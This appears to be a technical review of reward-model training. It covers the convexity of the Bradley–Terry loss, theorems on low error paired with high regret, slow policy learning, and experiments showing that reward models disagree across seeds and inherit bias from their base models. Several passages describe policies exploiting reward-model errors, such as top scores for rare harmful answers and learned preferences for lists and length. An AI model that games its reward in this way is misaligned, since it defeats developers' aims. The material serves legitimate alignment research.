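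Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. Wen and colleagues assume that all other directions are much steeper and that the river bends slowly. As evidence, they plotted the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a language model. Between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, the loss dipped and rose again, as it would between opposite hillsides. Between two checkpoints from the cooldown, it fell steadily.

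*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduling* (2025) supports this picture with two-dimensional plots that clearly show a valley at the start of the cooldown and only a basin at the end. The paper presents this as strong evidence. However, one axis of the plots runs from the weights before the cooldown to the final weights, so the plots were bound to show an overall fall in loss along it. Such plots of networks have also been misleading before, as with residual connections.

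A noisy quadratic loss gives the same drop without a winding river. Suppose the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction and the gradient there carries random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With a constant learning rate $h$, the noise eventually keeps the average excess loss in that direction at

$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{2(2-h\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda=\sigma=1$, this is 0.026 at $h=0.1$ and 0.0025 at $h=0.01$, and the loss settles near the smaller value within a few hundred steps of lowering the rate. In a flat direction with $\lambda=0.001$, 10,000 steps reduce the distance to the minimum by 63 per cent at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower. It is therefore better to train at the high rate first and lower it at the end, as on the river, although this loss is convex.

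The river valley account doesn't necessarily conflict with the convex bound. Wen and colleagues' assumptions allow the curvature along the river to be slightly positive or slightly negative, so a river valley may or may not be convex, and we cannot tell which from the drop in loss alone. Schaipp and colleagues call their account potentially much simpler, and it does need fewer assumptions about the landscape, but the river valley account leads to predictions that don't follow from the bound. Wen and colleagues argue that the hillsides come from words that are hard to predict because many continuations are possible, and the river from words that are nearly certain, such as those in factual statements. In a toy model of word pairs, the near-certain words were learned during the constant phase, and predictions of the uncertain ones improved during the cooldown.

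Curvature measurements could help distinguish between the explanations. Hu and co-authors found in 2024 that the curvature of the loss increases during the cooldown. A fixed quadratic has constant curvature, so it cannot produce this increase, and the last-step bound does not include curvature. The increase would be expected at the edge of stability, because a lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness.

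## Proofs about reward models and the policies trained on them

Developers fit a reward model by minimising a loss so that they can use it to train a policy that gives good responses. For this to work, reward model training must reach the lowest loss, and a model with the lowest loss must score responses accurately. The policy that is best according to those scores must also be good according to the true reward, and policy training must reach that policy. Convexity can guarantee only the first of these conditions, and only for some reward models. Other theorems address the remaining conditions, and several of them show that a condition can fail.

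### The Bradley–Terry loss

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score that a reward model gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than the other has a probability of about 88 per cent. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the comparison adds $-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ to the loss. This term is 0.127 when $\Delta=2$, 0.693 when $\Delta=0$ and 2.127 when $\Delta=-2$.

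The second derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is always positive. Since $\Delta$ is the difference between two scores, the loss is convex in the scores, but it is generally not convex in the weights of a network that produces them. Suppose the score is $w_1w_2$ times a single feature of the response, and this feature is 1 higher for the chosen response. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-w_1w_2})$. It is 0.018 at both $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ but 0.693 at their midpoint, so convexity fails as it did for the two-weight network.

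Even as a function of the scores, the loss has no single solution. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every difference unchanged, so two responses could score 3 and 1, or 103 and 101, with the same loss. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, therefore identify the scores only up to a constant that can vary with the prompt. The constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores highest, but the loss gives no basis for a rule such as "block every response that scores below zero".

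Pukdee and colleagues also work out which scores minimise the loss when data are unlimited and the scores can take any values. They study a common way of collecting comparisons, in which a language model produces $N$ responses and an annotator picks the best as the chosen response. If the rejected response is a separate random sample from the same model, the minimising scores rank every pair of responses in the same order as the true reward.

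It would not, however, show how much better one response is than another. If $N=4$ and each response is improbable, the minimising score is approximately $\log(4F^3)$ plus a constant, where $F$ is the share of the model's responses that are worse. The best response therefore scores about 2.08 higher than the median one, whether the median response is slightly worse or disastrous.

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same $N$ candidates. The response with the higher true reward then wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, and no finite scores minimise it unless something limits them.

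### A linear layer on frozen features

One way to avoid the non-convexity is to train only the last layer. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) takes a pretrained language model without its last layer as a fixed feature map $\phi(x,y)$ and sets the score to $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy on a reward model's scores.) Let $z_i$ be the features of the chosen response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. The loss becomes

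$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\big),$$

which is logistic regression and therefore convex in $\theta$. Its Hessian is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,\qquad \sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big).$$

Strong convexity requires the vectors $z_i$ to span the whole feature space. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every $z_i$, so the loss is flat in that direction. Strong convexity also requires the factor $\sigma'$ to stay well above zero. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proves that $\sigma'$ falls steadily on both sides of its peak at zero, where it equals 0.25. It is 0.105 at a score difference of 2 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10.

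Limiting the scores solves this problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, so no difference exceeds 1 and $\sigma'$ is at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of the matrices $z_iz_i^\top$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is positive, the loss is strongly convex over the weights that satisfy this limit, with $m$ equal to 0.18 times that eigenvalue. If the scores can differ by as much as 10, the guaranteed $m$ is about 4,000 times smaller.

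A ridge penalty is simpler because its strength is a valid $m$, as with least squares. All four convex guarantees then hold for the last layer. But *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) points out that the features can also change during reward training, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT. When they do, the problem is no longer convex.

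### When the best fit gives a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in the fixed features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise the loss, and $d$ the number of features. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

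for some constant $C$. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. However, the left-hand side gives little weight to errors in directions that the comparisons rarely cover.

A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response can therefore fail. Zhu and colleagues find that, for every number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which this policy's reward is on average at least 0.1 below the best achievable. Suppose, for example, that three responses, A, B and C, each have their own adjustable score, and that A is the best. People compare A with B 9,999 times and A with C once, and C's true score is 1 below A's.

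C still has a 27 per cent chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, minimising the loss pushes C's score above A's as far as the limits on the scores allow, and the policy then always gives C. The average shortfall is therefore at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it. If C's score ends up 4 above A's instead of 1 below, the error of 5 adds only $25/10{,}000$ to the squared bound, so the left-hand side can be as small as 0.05.

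Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. They prove that the policy's shortfall then shrinks at the same rate as the bound above, provided that the data cover good responses well enough. Pessimism changes how the policy uses the fitted reward model without improving the model's fit to the comparisons.

### COALA

Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA, trains a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model in two stages, both convex. The first solves the convex reformulation with sampled activation patterns and squared error. The second freezes the hidden units as well and trains only their outgoing weights, using a Bradley–Terry loss in which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. Feng and Pilanci prove that the second stage is a logistic regression and that accelerated gradient descent, a faster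 variant of gradient descent, brings its loss to within a constant times $1/k^2$ of the minimum after $k$ steps. However, their algorithm uses AdamW for this stage, which the theorem does not cover.

Feng and Pilanci claim that COALA can minimise this loss "to global optimality in polynomial time". They also state that COALA does not update the language model's weights. It learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, not the probability that the language model will produce a given text. The global optimum is therefore the best set of outgoing weights for fixed hidden units and features. The first stage chose those hidden units using a different loss, so other hidden units might give a lower preference loss. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that freezing the language model can also limit the result, for instance when its features lack the information to tell two responses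 apart.

They tested COALA on four data sets and six language models with 82 million to 8 billion weights. They mainly compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the preference data. For Llama-3.1-8B, an automatic judge compared each method's responses with those of a reference model, correcting for length. After training on tutoring conversations, COALA won 40.9 per cent of these comparisons and DPO 40.7 per cent. After training on film reviews, the figures were 27.6 and 21.8 per cent. On the tutoring data, COALA needed less than a fifth of DPO's computation.

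In a double-blind survey of 107 people, COALA won 39.1 per cent of the time on tutoring and 42.7 per cent on film reviews, against 28.8 and 24.8 per cent for DPO. The results are encouraging for a method that uses little compute, but they do not show that global optimality caused the improvement, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

The tutoring data also show why the value of a global minimum depends on the quality of the labels. A rule, not a person, labelled the 65,606 training pairs by treating the tutor's first reply in a conversation as better than a later one. The lowest possible loss on these data gives the best fit to that rule. Feng and Pilanci describe the rule as specific to this kind of dialogue and did not use it for the other three data sets.

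### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) assume only that a reward model's average error is small, however it was trained. They ask whether the best policy according to that model must have low regret. They call the combination of small average error and high regret an error–regret mismatch. Lukas Fluri gives the formal statements in a post on the forum LessWrong.

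Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. For a chatbot, $s$ is a prompt and $a$ a response. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$, with rewards counting less by a factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future. Regret is measured on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max J-J(\pi)}{\max J-\min J}.$$

Let $D$ be the distribution of the reward model's training data. Fluri and colleagues call $D$ safe for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret $L$ if every policy $\hat\pi$ has regret below $L$ whenever some reward model $\hat R$ satisfies two conditions:

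- Its average error $\mathbb E_D|\hat R-R|$, divided by the range of $R$, is at most $\epsilon$.
- No policy earns more total reward than $\hat\pi$ according to $\hat R$.

A single reward model that meets both conditions and leads to a regret of $L$ or more is enough to make $D$ unsafe.

Fluri and colleagues' positive theorem says that if $D$ gives every pair of situation and action a positive probability, then for any $L>0$ there is an $\epsilon>0$ for which $D$ is safe. As the permitted average error shrinks, $\hat R$ must come closer to $R$ everywhere, and eventually only policies with low regret can be optimal for it. How small the error must be depends on the rarest pair. It is enough that

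$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of }J}{\text{range of }R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

and Fluri and colleagues show that this bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

Suppose the rarest pair has probability one in a million and the tolerated regret is 0.1. Since $(1-\gamma)$ times the range of $J$ cannot exceed the range of $R$, the permitted error is at most $10^{-6}\times0.1/\sqrt2$, or about 7 in 100 million. If true rewards range from 0 to 10, the average error must stay below 0.0000007. Real language model responses are often much rarer than one in a million. A response of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million.

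The negative results reverse this argument. Suppose some bad policy has regret of at least $L$, and $D$ assigns a total probability below $\epsilon$ to everything this policy does. Let $\hat R$ equal $R$ except on that policy's behaviour, where it takes the highest value of $R$. The average error is then below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal for $\hat R$ because it earns the maximum reward at every step, so $D$ is unsafe.

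Fluri illustrates this with harmful answers written in an odd style, such as with every space replaced by a cat emoji. If one in 10,000 training examples is an answer like this, a reward model can give all of them the top score and still have an average error of at most 0.0001. Two training runs with different seeds could both achieve an error this low and still disagree completely about these answers.

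Collecting different data may not help, because every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose behaviour does not overlap. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 100 such policies, any data distribution must give the behaviour of at least one policy a total probability of no more than 1 per cent, and the same construction works for that policy. Fluri argues that this condition isn't unusual for chatbots, because each uncommon style of harmful answer gives another such policy.

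Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the language model before this training. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Fluri and colleagues prove that, even with this penalty, data sampled from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that is unlikely enough under that policy.

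The policy that maximises the penalised score gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$. In an example with $\lambda=0.1$, one bad response has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million, while all others have a true reward of 1. If the reward model scores the bad response 2.6 and the others correctly, the policy gives the bad response about 90 per cent of the time, even though the reward model's average error under the reference policy is only 0.0000026. Capping scores at 1 would prevent this failure, but might not help if many bad responses together had a much higher reference probability.

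With the penalty, a small enough error does guarantee that training lowers the regret, provided the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward. Without the penalty, Fluri and colleagues use a set of linear inequalities to describe exactly which data distributions are safe. But computing these inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so they are useful mainly for theory and toy problems.

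This analysis is worst-case, as Fluri emphasises in the post. The definition does not account for how likely training is to produce the harmful $\hat R$, and deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and leaves open how much the results explain failures in practice.

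*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves another worst-case bound, which shows that a better learning algorithm would not remove the problem entirely. For every learning algorithm, there is some true reward for which regret grows like the square root of the approximation error, the error that remains because no available reward function matches the true reward exactly.

### How policy training can avoid rare errors

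Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy is optimal for the reward model, but real training stops much earlier. Training typically uses policy gradient methods, which sample responses from the policy and make those that score above average more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a limited time, the reward model's errors on improbable responses have little effect on this process.

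They compare training on the reward model with training on the true reward, from the same starting policy. Suppose that the two rewards differ by at most $b$, and only on a set of responses whose total initial probability is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{b\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ bounds the length of the response features and $T$ is the training time. The total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of responses, then stays below or equal to $\epsilon$ until time $T$. If $b=B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the initial probability can be about nine in 10 million for $T=1$ but only four in 100 billion for $T=2$. The guarantee therefore weakens very quickly as training continues.

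Shang and colleagues prove this for a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy whose response probabilities depend on a linear function of fixed features. Their result doesn't contradict the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, because a policy can stay away from a bad optimum for a long time and still reach it eventually.

### Why a policy can learn slowly from accurate scores

The same dependence on probability can make policy training very slow. Suppose that the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response to a prompt and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for response $y$ is

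$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If all likely responses score close to the average, every term is small, because either the response is improbable or its score is close to $\bar r$. For two equally likely responses with scores of 1 and 0, each gradient has size 0.25. With scores of 0.51 and 0.49, it has size 0.005.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this argument to language models that write one token at a time. They measure how far apart the scores are by the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. For gradient descent with very small steps, they prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

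$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold smaller variance thus makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the starting gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and the policy cannot soon leave the flat region. The same minimum applies to the true reward and to the reward model's score.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. A perfectly accurate model can therefore give all the likely responses nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can take arbitrarily long to improve with such a model, but can improve quickly with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly and scores one good response far above all the others. The proof covers policies with a separate adjustable number for each response.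 If developers sample several responses and keep the highest-scoring one instead of training a policy, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward because repeatedly asking people would have been expensive. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other sources. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the scores were then put on a common scale. The table shows results for three of the five trained models, ArmoRM itself and the compressed version.

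| Scores used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

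The compressed true reward raised the policy's true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is not a general rule, since the experiment included only a few reward models and one of them was designed to be accurate but hard to learn from.

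Accuracy became more important in longer runs. With a trained reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy trained on the true reward directly, and it sometimes fell. In a second experiment, with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest rise in the true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no test of a reward model alone can show how well it will train a policy.

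Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, try to speed up training by spreading out the reward scores. They maximise the variance of the scores within each group of responses while keeping the mean, the allowed range and the order, though ties are permitted. Maximising a convex function is generally hard, but here the maximum lies at a corner of the permitted set, and the corners have a simple form in which the top responses get the highest allowed score, the bottom ones get the lowest, and any in between share one value.

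For example, if four equally likely responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjustment changes their scores to 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the variance from 0.035 to 0.25. Yang and colleagues report significantly more efficient training. But the adjustment also widens the gap between the second and third responses from 0.1 to 1, so if the reward model ranked those two wrongly, the error becomes ten times larger.

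Even with the true reward, a policy can take a long time to learn the best response. In an example by Shang and colleagues, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre one and then stalls. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 lets the policy move straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error grows without limit as the best response's initial probability shrinks.

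They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to the theory usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

### From a minimised loss to a good policy

| Step | What supports it | What can block it |
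|---|---|---|
| Training reached the lowest loss | Convexity, if only a linear layer on frozen features is trained | Training the features as well |
| The lowest loss gives accurate scores | The ranking theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, with unlimited data from the right kind of comparison | Biased labels, missing features or too few comparisons |
| The best policy for these scores has low regret | The positive theorem of Fluri and colleagues, if the error is extremely small, or the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, if the data cover good responses | Errors on rare responses |
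| Policy training reaches that policy | No general guarantee | Low reward variance, as Razin and colleagues show, or an attractive mediocre response |

A certificate that a reward model's loss is at its minimum settles only the first row. Low error on held-out comparisons is evidence for the second row, at least for responses like those compared, and can be good evidence even if nobody knows whether training reached a global minimum.

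The last two rows also have conflicting implications for training. Training the policy for longer, or spreading the scores out, helps it reach the best policy for the reward model. But if the reward model has serious errors on rare responses, that policy may be bad, and stopping early may give better results. Developers therefore need to check the policy's own responses during training, because neither the reward model's loss nor its score shows when the true reward has started to fall.

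## Experiments that train the same model several times

Fluri and colleagues proved that two reward models can both have a tiny average error and still disagree completely about rare responses. To measure how much real models disagree, researchers train the same model several times. They keep the data and loss fixed, change only the seed or the starting model, and compare the results on new inputs.

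Training the same model several times tests whether the guarantee of a single solution survives in neural networks. If the loss were strongly convex and every run reached its minimum, all runs would end with the same weights and give the same output for every input. If the outputs differ, either the loss has several minimisers or at least one run stopped before reaching the minimum. Researchers compare outputs instead of weights because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes.

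Agreement between a few runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If one run in ten ended at an unusual solution, five runs would all miss it 59 per cent of the time.

### Underspecification

In 2020, D'Amour and co-authors described a common problem they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces do reliably well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, but vary in how well they do on data from elsewhere.

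Suppose a reward model gives a response the score $w_1q+w_2l$, where $q$ is its quality and $l$ its length. In every training comparison, the chosen response is 1 higher on both. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(w_1+w_2)}\big),$$

so the data determine nothing about how to divide the total between the two weights. The weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both have a loss of 0.127, and both rank every held-out comparison of this kind correctly. But if a new pair contains a good short response and a bad long one, $(2,0)$ favours the good response and $(0,2)$ the bad one.

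This loss is convex, so underspecification can occur without bad local minima. Gradient descent changes both weights equally at every step, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. A ridge penalty would make the solution unique, but that solution has $w_1=w_2$ and still rewards length.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured underspecification in reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The pretraining seed set both the starting weights and the sample of text. No run used the whole text collection, so the five pretrained models were trained on different text from the same source.

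Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of an assistant's replies. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Eisenstein and colleagues then had a policy write 16 responses to each prompt and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. The last two columns of the table show how often two reward models chose the same response.

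| Task and model size | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million weights | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Replies, 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
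| Replies, 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

When reward models each chose the highest-scoring of 16 responses to a prompt, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 55 to 61 per cent of prompts, and models that shared a pretraining seed disagreed on 31 to 45 per cent. Larger models were more accurate, but among models that shared a pretraining seed, the larger ones agreed less often. Among models with different pretraining seeds, agreement rose slightly with size on replies but not on summaries. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, but this cannot explain the disagreement, because adding a constant to all 16 scores does not change which is highest.

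The choices would often differ even if several of the 16 responses were about equally good, so the scores are a better measure of how much the disagreement matters. With 3-billion-weight models and 64 summaries to choose from, selection raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 on the reward model used for selection, but only to 2.35 on models with a different pretraining seed. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore also appeared in the other models' scores, and the rest was specific to one reward model.

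Training a policy on the scores increased the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled the policy's responses during training on the summary task and compared how different reward models ranked them. The disagreement grew more when the penalty for leaving the reference policy was weak. One would expect this from underspecification, because the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the comparisons, and the data constrain the scores of such responses least.

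These results do not prove that the reward models are at separate minima, because for each run Eisenstein and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which need not be a minimum of the training loss. Either way, anyone who uses the scores cannot tell from held-out accuracy which of the 25 models to trust.

### What ensembles repair

A natural remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. The free constant does matter here, because a median or minimum is meaningless if each model adds a different constant to its scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss,

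$$0.01\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. It pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero and so fixes the constant.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the models' errors are. If each of five models has errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

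$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{5}\Big).$$

Averaging removes 80 per cent of the variance when $\rho=0$ but only 8 per cent when $\rho=0.9$. An ensemble should therefore work better if its members have different pretraining seeds, and in the experiments it did. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, for five-member ensembles of 3-billion-weight reward models combined by simple averaging.

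| Scores used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble with one pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

A larger T5 reward model scored the responses in these comparisons. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these data, to compare the responses. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles. On the assistant's replies, however, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. PaLM 2's ratings also showed more cases than the T5 model's scores in which further policy training made the responses worse.

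Ensembles of reward models reduced that deterioration but did not prevent it. Using the smallest reward models on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the penalty for leaving the reference policy by two thirds. With a single reward model, the score that the larger T5 model gave the resulting policy fell from −0.46 to −1.78. With the median of five reward models pretrained from different seeds, it fell from −0.32 to −0.87.

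On each of three tasks, all the reward models overrated the same feature of the output, so averaging them did not remove the error. About 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data contained a list, but roughly half of the trained policy's replies did, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

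In the quality-and-length example, five runs that all start from $(0,0)$ end with equal weights on quality and length, so all five overrate long responses. An ensemble can therefore agree on scores that are wrong, though disagreement is still a useful warning that the data do not fully determine the scores.

### Values inherited from the base model

Changing the seed alters a reward model at random, but starting reward training from a different language model can shift its scores in a consistent direction. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

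They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by the score each reward model gave them. Psychologists had already classified these words as expressing agency, such as "freedom" and "success", or communion, such as "love" and "friends". For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

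The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The effect is easier to see among the top ten words. For Gemma-based models, these included on average five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, they included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

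The public models also differed in training data and size, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, using the same comparisons and training settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then persisted to the end of the run at about step 9,600.

Larger sets of comparisons reduced the gap, but where the comparisons came from made little difference. The sets ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and Christian and colleagues conclude that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Every run passed over its data twice, so training took about 1,600 steps on the smallest set and 13,000 on the largest.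 The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more training steps.

The bias was present before reward training began. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the base models themselves gave to these words, they found the same pattern. They also compared every pair of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, 21 in all. Let $p$ be the probability that the Gemma model gives to a word and $q$ the probability that the Llama model gives to it. Their measure was

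$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p),$$

which is large only for words that at least one of the models is likely to use. In all 21 pairs it was higher for "freedom" than for "love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

Under strong convexity, the starting weights would not affect the result of a fully trained run, but here they clearly did. This may be because ordinary comparisons provide little information about whether "love" should outrank "freedom", so the loss is nearly flat in the directions that would change this ranking. The experiment did not measure curvature, so this explanation is an inference. The results also cover only one-word answers. Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary between seeds.

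### Ten scoring layers on one frozen model

In the experiments described so far, training changed the reward models' features as well as their final scoring layer, so the loss was not convex. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten scoring layers with a loss that looks convex, but the layers still gave different scores.

They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion weights, together with a single scoring layer, and stopped early once the loss reached 0.3. They then added nine more scoring layers, froze the rest of the model and trained only the scoring layers. Each scoring layer computes its own weighted sum of the model's 2,048 final features. Because these features are frozen, each layer's Bradley–Terry loss is convex in its weights.

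The table shows the average variance of the ten scores on four test sets. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20, and a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Test set | Score of the preferred response | Preferred minus rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Much of the variance in the first column comes from the free constant, which does not affect the ranking. Subtracting the rejected response's score removes this constant. That leaves almost no variance on the reasoning set, but the standard deviation on the chat set is still about 1.5, so the layers give different estimates of how much better one response is than the other.

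Banerjee and colleagues attribute this kind of variation partly to limited data and random batches, but neither can explain why the ten layers differ. The model computed all ten scores in a single pass, and training minimised the sum of the ten losses, so every layer learned from the same comparisons in the same batches. Two layers with identical starting weights would have received identical updates and stayed identical. The differences must have come from the starting weights, which Banerjee and colleagues do not specify.

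Training then probably stopped too soon to remove them. It lasted 2,060 steps, half a pass over the data, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 along a cosine curve. The optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so each weight could move only about 0.01 over the whole run. If Banerjee and colleagues drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of about 0.02, a common choice, the layers started too far apart for training to bring them together. Weight decay would eventually do so, but at the strength used it shrank the weights by only about 0.001 per cent during training.

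Weak curvature may also have contributed. It cannot create differences between the layers, but it makes them disappear more slowly, and in completely flat directions the loss never removes them. The published variances do not show how much of the spread lies in such directions.

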